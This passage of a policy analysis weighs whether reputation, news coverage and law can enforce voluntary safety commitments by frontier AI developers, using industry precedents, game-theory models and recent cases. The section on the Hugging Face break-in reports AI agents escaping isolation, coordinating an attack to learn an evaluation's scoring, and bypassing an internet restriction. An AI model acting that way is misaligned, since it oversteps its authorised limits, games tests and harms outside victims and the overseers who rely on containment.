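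Frontier AI has one advantage over the chemical industry because it has fewer firms. Few members of a group of 180 think their own conduct will change the group's reputation, but each member of a group of six can expect to bear a noticeable part of the harm from its own failures and can watch the others more easily. Economists have long argued that cooperation is easier in small groups, and King and Lenox mention DuPont as a firm so large that it might gain from raising the industry's standards even if others did nothing. Askell and colleagues list other conditions that help competitors cooperate, including trust and little to gain from cheating. Developers in a close race lack at least the second condition, because cheating could gain them a lot.

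The chemical industry later tightened Responsible Care. In 2002 it told the Duke Chronicle, the student newspaper at Lenox's university, that it had replaced the old codes with a modern management system and added a mandatory security programme with third-party verification (*Fuqua study finds pollution problems*). King wrote in Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* that, according to a federal report, his research with Lenox had directly helped to improve the programme. He had by then concluded that effective programmes need impartial checks and outside pressure, either from campaigners or the threat of government regulation.

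### The nuclear operators' institute

American nuclear operators built a stronger system. They founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, after the partial meltdown of a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. Like the chemical companies, they shared a reputation, since another serious accident anywhere could have turned the public against every reactor in the country. INPO inspects each plant with teams that include experienced staff from other plants, and gives its rating to the operator's chief executive. It keeps the ratings confidential, so customers play no part in enforcement.

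Peer pressure works better here because others can act on INPO's findings. The operators' mutual insurer considers the ratings when it sets premiums, so a badly run plant costs its owner more to insure. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the federal agency that licenses reactors, can close a plant. According to King and Lenox, INPO had twice chosen to show its assessment to the commission, which then made its own inspection and in one case ordered a shutdown.

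Two disclosures were enough to make the threat believable. The regulator raised *L* from embarrassment among colleagues to the income of an entire power station. INPO could then usually get its way in private, because an operator told to retrain its control-room staff knew it might lose that income if it refused.

INPO's contribution to the later improvement in American reactor safety is hard to measure, because the commission also tightened its own rules after Three Mile Island and operators gained experience. The industry was also unusually suited to peer review. Most utilities sold electricity in their own territories, so a manager from Ohio could inspect a plant in Georgia without learning anything that would help take its customers. An OpenAI engineer who inspected Anthropic's training runs would learn a great deal that could help OpenAI compete, so a readiness scheme would need independent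 assessors instead of the peer reviewers INPO uses.

The standards body that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning is more like the early Responsible Care. If a member rejected its advice, the body could not turn to an agency with the power to stop a training run. The developers could give the body some power by agreeing in advance that it may publish its findings about any member that ignores a warning. Publication would at least alert customers and insurers, though it would not shut anything down.

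### Models of a race with voluntary commitments

Nobody can run an experiment on an AI race, so some researchers study simplified mathematical models of one. Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021) use evolutionary game theory in *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*. In such models, players tend to copy whoever is doing well rather than work out the best strategy in advance, so successful strategies spread.

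In the basic model, two teams compete for a large prize. A safe team pays for precautions and moves at normal speed. An unsafe team pays nothing and moves faster, but if it wins, a disaster may wipe out everything it has gained. Suppose the prize is 100, an unsafe team is 1.5 times as fast, and the chance of disaster is 50%. Leaving aside the small costs and revenues along the way, and adjusting for the shorter time that a faster race takes, the average payoffs are:

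| | Other team is safe | Other team is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| A safe team gets | 50 | 0 |
| An unsafe team gets | 75 | 37.5 |

Each team does better by being unsafe, whatever the other does, yet both would be better off if both were safe. Han and colleagues find that this conflict exists only in a middle range of risk, from about a 33% to a 78% chance of disaster at the speed in the example. Teams facing a higher risk do better by being safe even without outside enforcement. At lower risks, speed is better for everyone in the model, and punishing all unsafe teams would do more harm than good.

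Han and colleagues then let the teams promise each other to act safely. A team may decline and take risks without punishment, but if both agree and one cheats, a sanction slows the cheat down. Either an outside institution or the other team can impose the sanction, though a team that does so also slows itself. In one set of calculations, the cheat's speed falls from 1.5 to 0.5 and the punishing team's from 1 to 0.7. With such sanctions available, voluntary commitments led to socially beneficial outcomes at every level of risk the researchers considered for a short race. At middle levels of risk, they produced more safety than punishment without prior commitments did.

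This is encouraging for a charter, because companies that choose to join one expose themselves to penalties they would otherwise escape. But joining is the only voluntary part of the model. The agreement is binding, the other team can see a breach, and the sanction threatens what the teams are racing to win. A certificate board has no comparable sanction. It can reduce a developer's sales by withdrawing a certificate, but the developer can still train its next model at full speed. If a cloud company refused computing power to a developer in breach, that would be closer to the sanction in the model.

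The model also counts only the teams' own gains and losses. In the low-risk range, unsafe development can count as socially desirable even with a 30% chance of disaster, because the winner loses its prize and no one else is harmed. If the disaster could kill people outside the race, society might want safety at a far lower risk than in the model, while the teams' incentives would stay the same. The claim that commitments avoid over-regulation therefore depends on leaving out the harms that worry people most about frontier AI.

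### News coverage as a regulator

Customers can punish a breach only if they hear about it, and they often hear about it from journalists. *Can Media Act as a Soft Regulator of Safe AI Development?* (Correia da Fonseca, Fernandes, Han and colleagues, 2025) models news coverage as the only check on developers. It cites three cases in which coverage worked. Google improved its AI search answers after one recommended putting glue on pizza, Apple changed how its contractors reviewed Siri recordings, and OpenAI dropped contract clauses that stopped departing staff from criticising it. In all three, the people affected were the company's own users or employees.

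Developers in the model make either safe or unsafe products, and safe ones cost more to make. A user gains from adopting a safe product and loses a larger amount from adopting an unsafe one. Users can adopt everything, adopt nothing, or follow one of two news sources. The good source investigates developers and is right with probability *q*, but costs the user something. The bad source is free and no more accurate than a coin toss.

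Reputation deters more when the source is more accurate. Suppose every user follows the good source, which is right with probability *q*, and each adoption is worth *b* to the developer. A safe developer wins a share *q* of users and an unsafe one wins 1 − *q*, so safety pays only if it costs less than (2*q* − 1) × *b*. If the source is right nine times in ten, a developer will spend up to 80% of *b* on safety. If it is right six times in ten, the limit is 20%. If its reports are random, the limit is zero, because users reject safe and unsafe developers equally often.

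Correia da Fonseca and colleagues ran the model with many combinations of costs and accuracy. News coverage could lead to widespread adoption of safe products, but cooperation collapsed when reports were too unreliable or when either investigation or safety cost too much. The more expensive investigation became, the more accurate the reports had to be.

Reputation can also deter less when nearly all developers are safe. A user who adopts everything then does better than one who pays for careful reporting, because the reporting costs money and occasionally leads its reader to avoid a good product by mistake. Users therefore have reason to stop paying for it, and if they do, a developer that cuts corners is less likely to lose them. Buyers could likewise stop reading the conditions on a readiness certificate after several years without a scandal.

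A related model, *Media and responsible AI governance* (2025), adds regulators and lets journalists respond to incentives too. In this model, factual reporting can collapse, and unsafe development then increases. When the media investigate developers well, regulators have less need to check them and invest too little in doing so. Good journalism could therefore leave only the media watching developers, and if the media later lost interest or money, no one would be ready to take over.

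Neither media model shows how strongly news coverage deters real developers. The researchers chose the costs and accuracy instead of measuring them, and a frontier developer deciding about one enormous training run is not much like a member of a large population that copies successful neighbours. In the model by Correia da Fonseca and colleagues, an unsafe product also hurts the user who adopts it, so users want to know about safety for their own sake. The model therefore does not test whether news coverage would protect strangers, which would require users to give up a product that works well for them because it might harm someone else.

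## What AI developers did with their promises

AI developers have made public safety promises since 2023, so outsiders can now compare some of them with what the companies did. This record is the most direct evidence on the last two premises: that others detect and punish a broken promise, and that the developer loses more than it gained by breaking it.

### The White House commitments of 2023

Seven companies made the first White House commitments in July 2023, eight more joined that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, checked how far all sixteen had kept them. They divided the eight commitments into 30 indicators, each based on a phrase from the original text, such as limiting access to model weights to relevant staff. A company scored a point for each indicator its own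 public documents showed it had met by the end of 2024. Two researchers scored every company separately and agreed on about three-quarters of the 480 scores, and the full team of four settled the rest.

The sixteen companies scored 52% on average. OpenAI did best with 83%, ahead of Anthropic with 80% and Google with 77%, while Apple came last with 13%. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and eleven scored zero. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft did best on this commitment, but each met only two of its three indicators.

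These scores measure disclosure, so a company that protects its weights well but publishes nothing about it gets the same zero as one that leaves them unprotected. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this, and point out that most of the commitments did not include a promise to publish anything. Companies also have a good reason not to describe their security in detail, since doing so could help a thief. But every indicator for weight security was met by at least one company's public documents, so the others could probably have disclosed more without much danger.

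The scoring could also overstate a company's performance. Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with child protection organisations, although the encryption on its platforms makes abuse harder to detect. Companies did best on watermarks and other ways of marking AI-made content, averaging 92%, but several got full marks only because they make no audio or image models. The study has no measurements from before the commitments, so it can't show whether the promises changed anything. For example, all sixteen companies reported what their models could do, but they had strong commercial reasons to do that anyway.

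A company could also keep a commitment in a way that achieved little. Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House*, published a year after the first signing, gives the example of bug bounties, rewards for outsiders who report faults. Google, Microsoft and Meta offered them as promised, but their programmes excluded important problems, such as ways of tricking a model into helping with misuse. The independent researcher Zach Stein-Perlman thought the wording was so vague that even these programmes arguably complied. Such means-ends decoupling leaves critics with no clear breach to punish.

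### The Seoul deadline

The Seoul commitments of May 2024 were easier to check because they had a deadline. Each company was to publish a safety framework by the next AI summit, which opened in Paris on 10 February 2025. The framework was to set out the thresholds above which the company would consider risks intolerable. Companies also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds (AGORA, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024*, 2024). The commitments allow a company to change its approach if it explains the change publicly.

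Nine of the sixteen original signatories had published a framework by the deadline: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Naver and OpenAI. xAI had published a draft. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists Inflection, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu as having no framework. IBM had summarised its existing practices instead, and Samsung had published a framework only for AI that runs on its devices.

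The deadline probably helped, because five of the nine frameworks appeared in the last week or so before the summit. Companies that had already written one had not needed it. But publishing a framework was the easiest part of the promise. The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, graded all sixteen companies on whether their policies contained everything they had promised. Ten fell short, including six that got an F or another low grade. Anthropic got the best grade, a B−.

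All six low grades were Fs, but they seem to have done the companies little harm. Mistral still had no framework in September 2025, when it raised €1.7 billion from investors. By that December, xAI and two later signatories, Magic and Nvidia, had brought the number of companies with frameworks to twelve. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) counts eight of the twenty eventual signatories that still had none, including all three Chinese ones.

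xAI's draft came with a promise of its own, to publish a final version by 10 May 2025. The company missed that date too, and the Midas Project noticed, according to Çelebi (2025), in *xAI misses its own AI safety deadline so what now*. In July xAI released Grok 4 without the safety report that leading developers usually publish with a new model, although, as Fortune (2025) pointed out, it had agreed in Seoul to disclose what its models could do. The Pentagon gave xAI a contract worth up to $200 million that same month. xAI published a final framework in August and revised it at the end of December. xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025) states that it complies with a Californian law, which took effect two days after the date on the document.

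*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve published frameworks against 65 criteria and gave them low marks. It found many commitments so vague that outsiders could not predict what a company would do or determine whether it had kept its word. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) found that four of the twelve, those of Amazon, Cohere, Naver and xAI, set no conditions for halting the development of a model, although the Seoul text covers development as well as release.

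### Grades from the Future of Life Institute

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against large-scale risks from AI, grades developers twice a year. Its *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, assesses nine companies. Institute staff collected evidence up to 3 June from public documents and a questionnaire that five of the companies answered. The evidence covered 37 indicators in six areas, such as risk assessment, governance and safety frameworks. Seven outside experts then graded each company in the areas they knew best, and the institute averaged the results.

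The table sets these grades beside the two earlier records.

| Company | White House score | Framework by the Seoul deadline | Grade in July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | Yes | C+ |
| OpenAI | 83% | Yes | C |
| Google | 77% | Yes | C |
| Meta | 67% | Yes | D+ |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) | Did not sign | No | D− |
| Alibaba Cloud | Did not sign | Did not sign | D− |
| xAI | Did not sign | Draft only | F |
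| DeepSeek | Did not sign | Did not sign | F |
| Mistral | Did not sign | No | F |

The three measures mostly agree, but they are not independent. All of them give higher scores to companies that publish a lot, and the index counts the Seoul commitments among its indicators. The index also gives credit for answering the institute's own questionnaire and for endorsing a 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence, so a company that disagrees with the institute about policy is at a disadvantage. Mistral told the news agency AFP that the framework did not suit how it develops models, according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*. Mistral's models are open, while those of the three top companies are mostly closed.

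The institute acknowledges that it has to assume companies' official reports are true, and that it does not assess how well they protect their model weights because they rarely disclose this. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) adds that the scores do not certify how safely a particular model performs. A buyer could still use the index to compare developers, which GNI's nineteen favourable findings do not allow. But a poor grade brings no automatic consequence, and a company can stop cooperating. xAI, which fell from fourth place to seventh, answered the previous questionnaire but not this one.

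### A fifth of OpenAI's computing power

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team to work out how to control AI systems much more intelligent than people. Co-founder Ilya Sutskever and researcher Jan Leike led the team. OpenAI promised to devote 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to this problem over the next four years.

The promise set no schedule, and OpenAI did not publish figures that would have let outsiders check it. Sutskever and Leike both left in May 2024, and Leike wrote publicly that his team had struggled to get computing power and that safety had come second to new products. OpenAI dissolved the team. Fortune reported the same month, citing unnamed people, that the team had never received anything near its promised share and that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down the team's requests.

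That summer a group of US senators asked OpenAI whether it would honour the pledge. The company replied that it had always meant the 20% for safety work across the company, not for one team. The 2023 announcement had tied the computing power to controlling superintelligent systems, so this was at best a generous reading. This reading also made the promise much easier to keep, because "safety work" can include tests a company would run on its products anyway.

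OpenAI's main penalty was losing staff. Leike joined Anthropic within weeks, and several other safety researchers left during the same year. Losing them to a rival hurts because the industry has few such specialists. Investors did not seem to mind. In October 2024 they put $6.6 billion into OpenAI at a valuation of $157 billion, nearly twice its value at the start of the year. They may have known about the broken promise and cared more about the growth of ChatGPT.

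### Gemini 2.5 Pro's missing model card

In 2023, Google and other companies promised the White House that they would publish a report with each major new model. On 25 March 2025, Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its most capable model, without a model card, the document that describes a model's abilities, limits and safety tests. Google told Fortune on 2 April that it had tested the model before release and that the documents were "forthcoming". They had still not appeared a week later (Fortune, 2025). Google also described the release as experimental, although anyone could use the model.

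Google published a short model card in mid-April, about three weeks after the release, and critics complained that it contained little detail. In August, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing the company of breaking its Seoul commitment. Google maintained that it was keeping its commitments. It has some basis for this claim, because the Seoul text commits companies to report publicly on their models' capabilities and limits but sets no deadline.

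Anyone could see that the model card was missing, and journalists noticed within days. Detection was therefore almost certain, yet the breach seems to have brought Google only some bad publicity. The delay did no obvious harm to users, so they had little reason to leave. Earlier that year, OpenAI had published the safety documents for its Deep Research tool weeks late, so a customer who cared about punctual model cards had few alternatives.

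### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, once committed the company to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place. A new version without that commitment took effect on 24 February 2026. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The company argued that if a careful developer stops alone, less careful ones set the pace, which could leave everyone less safe.

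This argument is serious, because a pause by one company in a close race might delay dangerous models by only a few weeks. But the race was foreseeable, and a pledge to pause matters most when it is hard to keep. The Future of Life Institute found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened similar pledges too, and its reviewers wrote of a "moving goalpost". Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) read the report as suggesting that voluntary safety rules were eroding before governments had a lasting replacement.

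Anthropic, OpenAI and the head of Google DeepMind have since said that they support having the option to slow or pause frontier development. But these statements apply only if well-resourced developers in several countries, including China, stop at the same time on terms everyone can verify. Because no company has to move first, none can break such a promise on its own.

Anthropic suffered little visible harm. The institute urged it to restore the pledge but still ranked it first, with the same C+ as in the previous edition. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #195* noted that the company sold shares to the public for the first time later in 2026. Some researchers and customers may have thought less of the company, but there is no good measure of how many acted on that.

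The deterrence condition doesn't cover what Anthropic did here. It assumes that a developer either keeps a promise or cheats, but Anthropic openly rewrote its promise before any public test of it. Nobody caught Anthropic in a lie, so a bank had no new reason to doubt its honesty about other things. A developer that writes its own rules can usually avoid a penalty this way. A readiness certificate would make that harder, because the board would write the criteria and a developer that dropped one would lose the certificate.

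That same week, Anthropic was also refusing to give up its two limits on military use, and it lost the Pentagon's business as a result. The company evidently will keep some promises even when doing so loses it business. One possible reason for the difference is that the limits lost it one customer, while a pause could have made it fall behind its competitors.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

The largest recent test of these promises came between 11 and 13 July 2026, when OpenAI agents taking part in an evaluation of their hacking skills broke into Hugging Face. METR found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep isolated from each other, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. They seem to have been trying mainly to find out how the evaluation's scoring worked.

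Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. Four days later, OpenAI concluded that its own agents were probably responsible, and it published a technical report in August. Detection was quick because the victim had strong reasons to investigate and speak up. Nobody outside OpenAI would have had those reasons if the agents had stayed on the company's own computers.

The break-in was an accident, so it is an imperfect test of whether reputation deters deliberate breaches. The New York Times described emails in which executives pressed for faster testing, and that pressure is closer to a broken promise. Still, if customers punish developers for unsafe conduct at all, they should have reacted to an incident this large.

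OpenAI took the most expensive steps that followed. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), the company announced on 18 August that it had paused some training of its latest models for two weeks. Its largest planned training run stayed on hold until 28 August. On 20 September, an agent in another training run bypassed a restriction on internet access, and OpenAI then paused further work on its most capable models. Reuters reported on 28 September, citing the Wall Street Journal, that OpenAI had also shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests.

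These measures slowed OpenAI in a close race, as it complained in November. But they do not show that reputation works. A company whose agents keep escaping has good reason to stop and repair its controls even if no customer hears about the escapes, since the next victim might sue. The delay was also fairly short. By the time Anthropic sold its shares, OpenAI had released two newer models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol.

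In September Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry into OpenAI over the break-in. On 30 September the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces American consumer protection law, confirmed that it was investigating several AI developers. Axios reported that this investigation had begun before OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack, so the break-in can't have been the original cause, though it may have added urgency.

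The evidence on staff is mixed. The best-known resignation of those weeks was at Anthropic, where the researcher Jacob Coxon quit in September and warned that AI could kill everyone. The best-known departures from OpenAI were those of the safety researchers Korbak, Balesni and Wang, whom the company dismissed.

### Revenue after the break-in

OpenAI's sales appear to have grown quickly after the incident. The Business Times reported on 13 August that its annualised revenue (recent revenue scaled up to a full year) had passed $40 billion (*ChatGPT maker OpenAI's revenue run rate tops US$40 billion ahead of IPO*, 2026). On 29 September, Axios put it at almost $70 billion (*OpenAI's annual recurring revenue nears $70B*, 2026). OpenAI was reportedly seeking a $1.4 trillion valuation that month, compared with $852 billion in March.

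The revenue figures don't show that customers were indifferent. The second figure comes from unnamed sources, and a rise of about 75% in less than seven weeks is fast enough to suggest that the two reports may have measured revenue differently. OpenAI also began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, and a much stronger model would attract customers regardless of what happened in July.

Growth can also hide a large penalty. Suppose OpenAI would have reached $78 billion without the break-in, but distrust drove away a tenth of this business. It would still have reported about $70 billion, and that figure would not have revealed the loss of nearly $8 billion a year. To find the loss, a researcher would need to know which customers left or chose another supplier, and why.

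Comparing OpenAI with a rival would not solve the problem. Anthropic, its main competitor and the obvious choice, disclosed on 30 July that its models had broken into three organisations during badly configured tests. A customer that wanted to punish OpenAI for the break-in would have found a similar problem at Anthropic. As in the chemical industry, some of the damage may have fallen on every developer at once, and comparing them would not reveal it.

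Arthur Andersen's clients deserted it within months, but the figures rule out a similar collapse at OpenAI. Most of OpenAI's customers had lost nothing in the attack, so this fits the British and American studies, which found no clear reputational loss when a company harmed outsiders.

### Why share prices say little so far

Event studies of share prices could in principle separate the effects of reputation from those of growth. There seems to be no published event study of broken AI safety commitments, and the three changed promises show why it would be difficult to do one. OpenAI and Anthropic had no publicly traded shares when they changed theirs. Microsoft owns a large stake in OpenAI, but it has so many other businesses that a modest loss at OpenAI would hardly move its share price.

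Google's parent company, Alphabet, is publicly traded, but Fortune's article about the missing model card appeared on 9 April 2025, the day President Trump suspended many of his new tariffs and the main American share index rose by 9.5%. With the market moving that much, any estimate of how the late model card affected Alphabet's share price would be far too uncertain to be useful.

Alphabet's shares have reacted strongly to a different kind of AI failure. In February 2023 they fell by more than 7% in a day, a loss of about $100 billion, after an advertisement showed Google's chatbot Bard making a false claim about a space telescope. Investors were also worried about a new AI search service from Microsoft, so the mistake does not account for the whole fall. But unlike a late model card, the mistake suggested that Google's product was worse than its rival's, which matters directly to customers.

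Now that Anthropic has sold shares to the public, its next broken or abandoned promise will be easier to study. Investors will also know more about the company, because it has to publish regular accounts.

### Who applied the pressure

Customers are almost absent from these cases. Former employees revealed what had happened to OpenAI's computing pledge, journalists and British parliamentarians pressed Google about its model card, and watchdog groups tracked the Seoul deadline. Hugging Face, the victim, disclosed the break-in. Some large customers may have complained privately or asked for stricter contracts, which would leave no public record. But no major buyer appears to have announced leaving a developer over a broken safety commitment. The Pentagon, the one buyer that publicly punished a developer, did so because Anthropic kept its limits.

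Wiblin's *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* reports that four in five Americans want the government to keep AI safety rules even if they slow development, and that 67% think AI is advancing too quickly. He estimates that AI was the fourth or fifth most important reason for the voter backlash in the 2026 congressional elections. Protesters also gathered at Anthropic around the time of its share sale.

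People can hold these views and still pay for the strongest model they can get. A customer who gives it up loses a useful tool without noticeably changing how any company trains its next model, whereas a rule would bind every developer at once. Opinion polls may therefore overstate the risk that a developer will lose customers, and be a better guide to the risk that Congress will regulate it.

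## What the law adds to a voluntary certificate

Customers have rarely punished a developer for breaking a safety promise, so many supporters of certification look to the law for help. Reputation can work without the law, as when Alphabet's shares fell after Bard's mistake although no regulator had stepped in. Some supporters' claim that reputation works only with law behind it is therefore too strong as a general rule. It fits better when the victims are outsiders. Nuclear operators listened to their institute partly because a federal agency could close a plant. Even the British financial firms suffered their reputational losses after a regulator had established and announced the facts.

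A government can support a voluntary certificate by punishing companies that lie about their safety work or by rewarding companies that obtain the certificate. It can also make the checks compulsory.

### When a broken promise counts as deception

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces the American law against deceptive business practices. It treats a claim as deceptive if the claim is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably and is material, meaning likely to affect what they buy or do. The FTC presumes that express claims are material, and it does not have to prove that the company meant to deceive. A company can't defend itself by saying the claim was voluntary.

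In November 2014 the FTC used this rule against TRUSTe, whose privacy seal had attracted untrustworthy websites. TRUSTe had told the public that it rechecked every certified company each year, but according to the FTC, it skipped this check more than 1,000 times between 2006 and 2013. It had also let clients keep describing it as a non-profit after it became a for-profit company. TRUSTe settled for $200,000 and agreed not to misrepresent its checks again. That was less than $200 for each skipped check, which may be less than a proper check would have cost.

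The FTC can act against certified companies as well as certifiers. In January 2014, twelve companies settled FTC charges that they had falsely claimed to hold current certification under a scheme for transferring personal data from Europe. A developer that kept advertising a readiness certificate after the board had withdrawn it would risk similar charges.

Deception law could also apply to claims made under the White House Accord, even though the Accord has no legal force. If a signatory falsely announces that it has hired an independent auditor, the FTC could treat the announcement as deceptive. A statement that the company takes safety seriously would be much harder to prove false. A certificate with published criteria would therefore give the FTC something more definite to enforce than most promises developers have made so far.

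Promises about the future are also hard to enforce, because a company may honestly change its mind. Anthropic announced that it was dropping its pledge to pause, so a regulator would have to show that the company never meant the pledge or that it misled customers while the pledge was in force. OpenAI's promise of computing power for safety research may also not have been material, since few people chose ChatGPT because of it.

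The penalty for a first offence is often small. The FTC usually can't fine a company just for breaking the general rule against deception. It first obtains an order, typically lasting 20 years, and can then seek more than $50,000 for each violation of that order. The total can be large, as in 2019, when Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion for breaking an earlier privacy order. Some state laws also let individuals sue. Connecticut courts may award them punitive damages (Connecticut General Assembly, 2026).

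Deception law has the awkward side effect of letting a company avoid liability for broken promises by making none. A careful developer that publishes 40 specific commitments takes on more legal risk than a careless one that publishes none.

### California's SB 53

California has removed part of this advantage of silence. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect in January 2026, requires large frontier developers to write, publish, implement and comply with a safety framework, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026). These frameworks are no longer purely voluntary, though the companies still choose most of what goes into them.

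The law also forbids materially false statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk or whether it follows its framework, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. The state attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation and does not have to show that a customer relied on the promise. This makes SB 53 better suited than ordinary deception law to harms suffered by people who are not the developer's customers.

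A single maximum penalty is still tiny compared with the $500 million that an early release was worth in the earlier example. Several violations would bring larger fines, and a public finding against a developer might hurt it more than the fine. But the attorney general first has to discover the breach. An earlier version of SB 53 would have required annual independent audits, but the legislature removed that requirement before passing the bill. Enforcement therefore depends on incident reports, employees who come forward, and what outsiders can observe.

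A developer may also weaken its framework, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Anthropic's change to its pledge would probably have been lawful under this rule.

SB 53 could still strengthen a readiness certificate without new legislation. If a developer's framework said it would use its most capable models only while it held a valid certificate, the law's requirement that developers follow their frameworks would probably make that commitment enforceable. The developer could remove the commitment, but would have to do so publicly.

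### Ball's exchange of certification for legal protection

A law that punishes lies gives developers no reason to apply for a certificate. Dean Ball, a policy fellow at Fathom who has also advised the White House on AI, proposed a legal incentive in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025). Under his proposal, the government would authorise several private bodies to oversee developers. A developer could choose to join one, and the body would check whether it met a heightened standard of care. In return, the law would protect the developer from tort liability (lawsuits by people who were harmed) when customers misused its models.

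Suppose a criminal uses a certified developer's model to write malicious software that shuts down a hospital. The hospital could sue the criminal, but not the developer for the criminal's misuse. This protection from lawsuits would not change civil rights or consumer protection law, and it might not have covered the break-in at Hugging Face, which involved no misuse by a customer.

Like the readiness certificate, the proposal applies to the company, not to a single model. Ball argues that models, which get small updates almost every week, change too often to be a sensible unit of regulation, and that oversight should also cover internal models and business practices. The private bodies would compete on cost and technical standards. A developer that disliked all of them could stay under ordinary law.

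Legal protection could make a certificate worth having even if no buyer cared about it. If a developer expected to pay $80 million a year in claims over customers' misuse, full protection would more than cover the $50 million that assessment and safeguards cost in the earlier example. But American courts are often reluctant to hold a company responsible for a stranger's crime, so a developer might expect to pay only $10 million a year, and the protection would then be worth far less than the certificate cost. Protection would also appeal most to developers whose models customers misuse most, so the private body would have to be willing to reject them.

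### What became of SB 813

California's SB 813 began as a much broader version of this exchange. Under the March 2025 text, a developer could defeat a claim for injury or property damage by showing that a private body had certified its model. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) described this as near-total immunity, because the only exception was for intentional misconduct. The immunity also covered businesses that used the model. In the committee's example, a company notices serious faults in certified software for self-driving vehicles but sends its fleet out anyway, and one of the vehicles kills a pedestrian. The pedestrian's family could not sue the company or the software's developer.

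The bill's author, Senator Jerry McNerney, agreed to replace the immunity with a presumption that the developer of a certified model had taken due care. A victim could overcome the presumption with contrary evidence. This protected developers much less than immunity, since someone who sues for negligence normally has to produce such evidence anyway. Successive summaries in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) show that the legislature later deleted the presumption too.

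SB 813 is now Chapter 179 of California's laws of 2026. According to the state's record, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), the Senate accepted the final amendments by 37 votes to 0 on 30 August, and Governor Gavin Newsom signed the bill on 9 September. LawAI wrote in August 2026 that the bill had failed, but it had only stalled the year before, as Axios' *Bill spotlight* reported.

The final law no longer includes a liability shield. If someone sues over harm caused by an AI system, an auditor's examination of the system under a standard identified by the state is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. This provision probably changes little. The Consumer Attorneys of California, who opposed the original bill, had pointed out that courts can consider whether a company followed good safety standards.

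The remaining provisions create a form of accreditation for auditors. By 1 January 2028 a California agency must set criteria for designating auditors as independent verification organisations (IVOs) and procedures for suspending them. An IVO may accept market-rate fees from the company it assesses, but not fees that depend on the result. The law does not require any developer to hire an IVO, and the state will not endorse any AI system. The law could help a readiness board find competent assessors, but it gives developers little new reason to apply for a certificate.

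### Connecticut's pilot and the European code

Connecticut kept more of the original idea. Governor Ned Lamont signed an AI law containing a pilot for IVOs on 27 May 2026. A second act, the Connecticut General Assembly's Public Act No. 26-100 (2026), rewrote the pilot. The state's consumer protection department may approve up to five organisations, which will assess whether AI models follow best practices for preventing injury, property damage and other harms. According to LawAI, their certification would help a company in court but not fully shield it.

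Each organisation must propose its own definition of acceptable risk, with measures and targets (Connecticut General Assembly, 2026). This lets the state compare five approaches, but an organisation could propose targets that its future clients could easily meet. The section creating the pilot takes effect on 1 October 2027, and the pilot ends on 31 March 2031, so it will take some years to learn from it whether a modest legal reward attracts developers.

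The European Union offers a different reward, easier dealings with the regulator. Its AI Act imposes duties on developers of general-purpose models, and in July 2025 the European Commission published a voluntary code of practice on how to fulfil them. A developer that signs can show that it complies with the Act by following the code, and the Commission concentrates on whether it does. A developer that does not sign must prove compliance another way and can expect more requests for information. The Commission may also take a signatory's commitments into account when it sets fines, which can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

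Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed the code. Meta refused, arguing that it created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, which applies to the most capable models and normally calls for outside evaluators. Mistral and xAI had missed the Seoul deadline for a final framework, so their signatures suggest that reluctant companies are more likely to sign a voluntary code when they would otherwise face the same law without it. But companies can sign without complying, as happened with the Seoul commitments.

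### Does a shield make developers careless?

The Senate committee argued that a certified developer with immunity would do what the certifier required and little more. Companies using the model might avoid investigating its dangers so that no one could accuse them of causing harm intentionally.

Suppose a new safeguard costs $20 million a year and would prevent $50 million of expected harm to other people. A developer that had to pay for all the harm would buy the safeguard. A developer with full immunity would save nothing by buying it, so it would do so only if the certificate required it. Criteria written a year earlier might not mention the safeguard. Immunity therefore makes means-ends decoupling more harmful, because it removes a reason to deal with dangers that the criteria miss.

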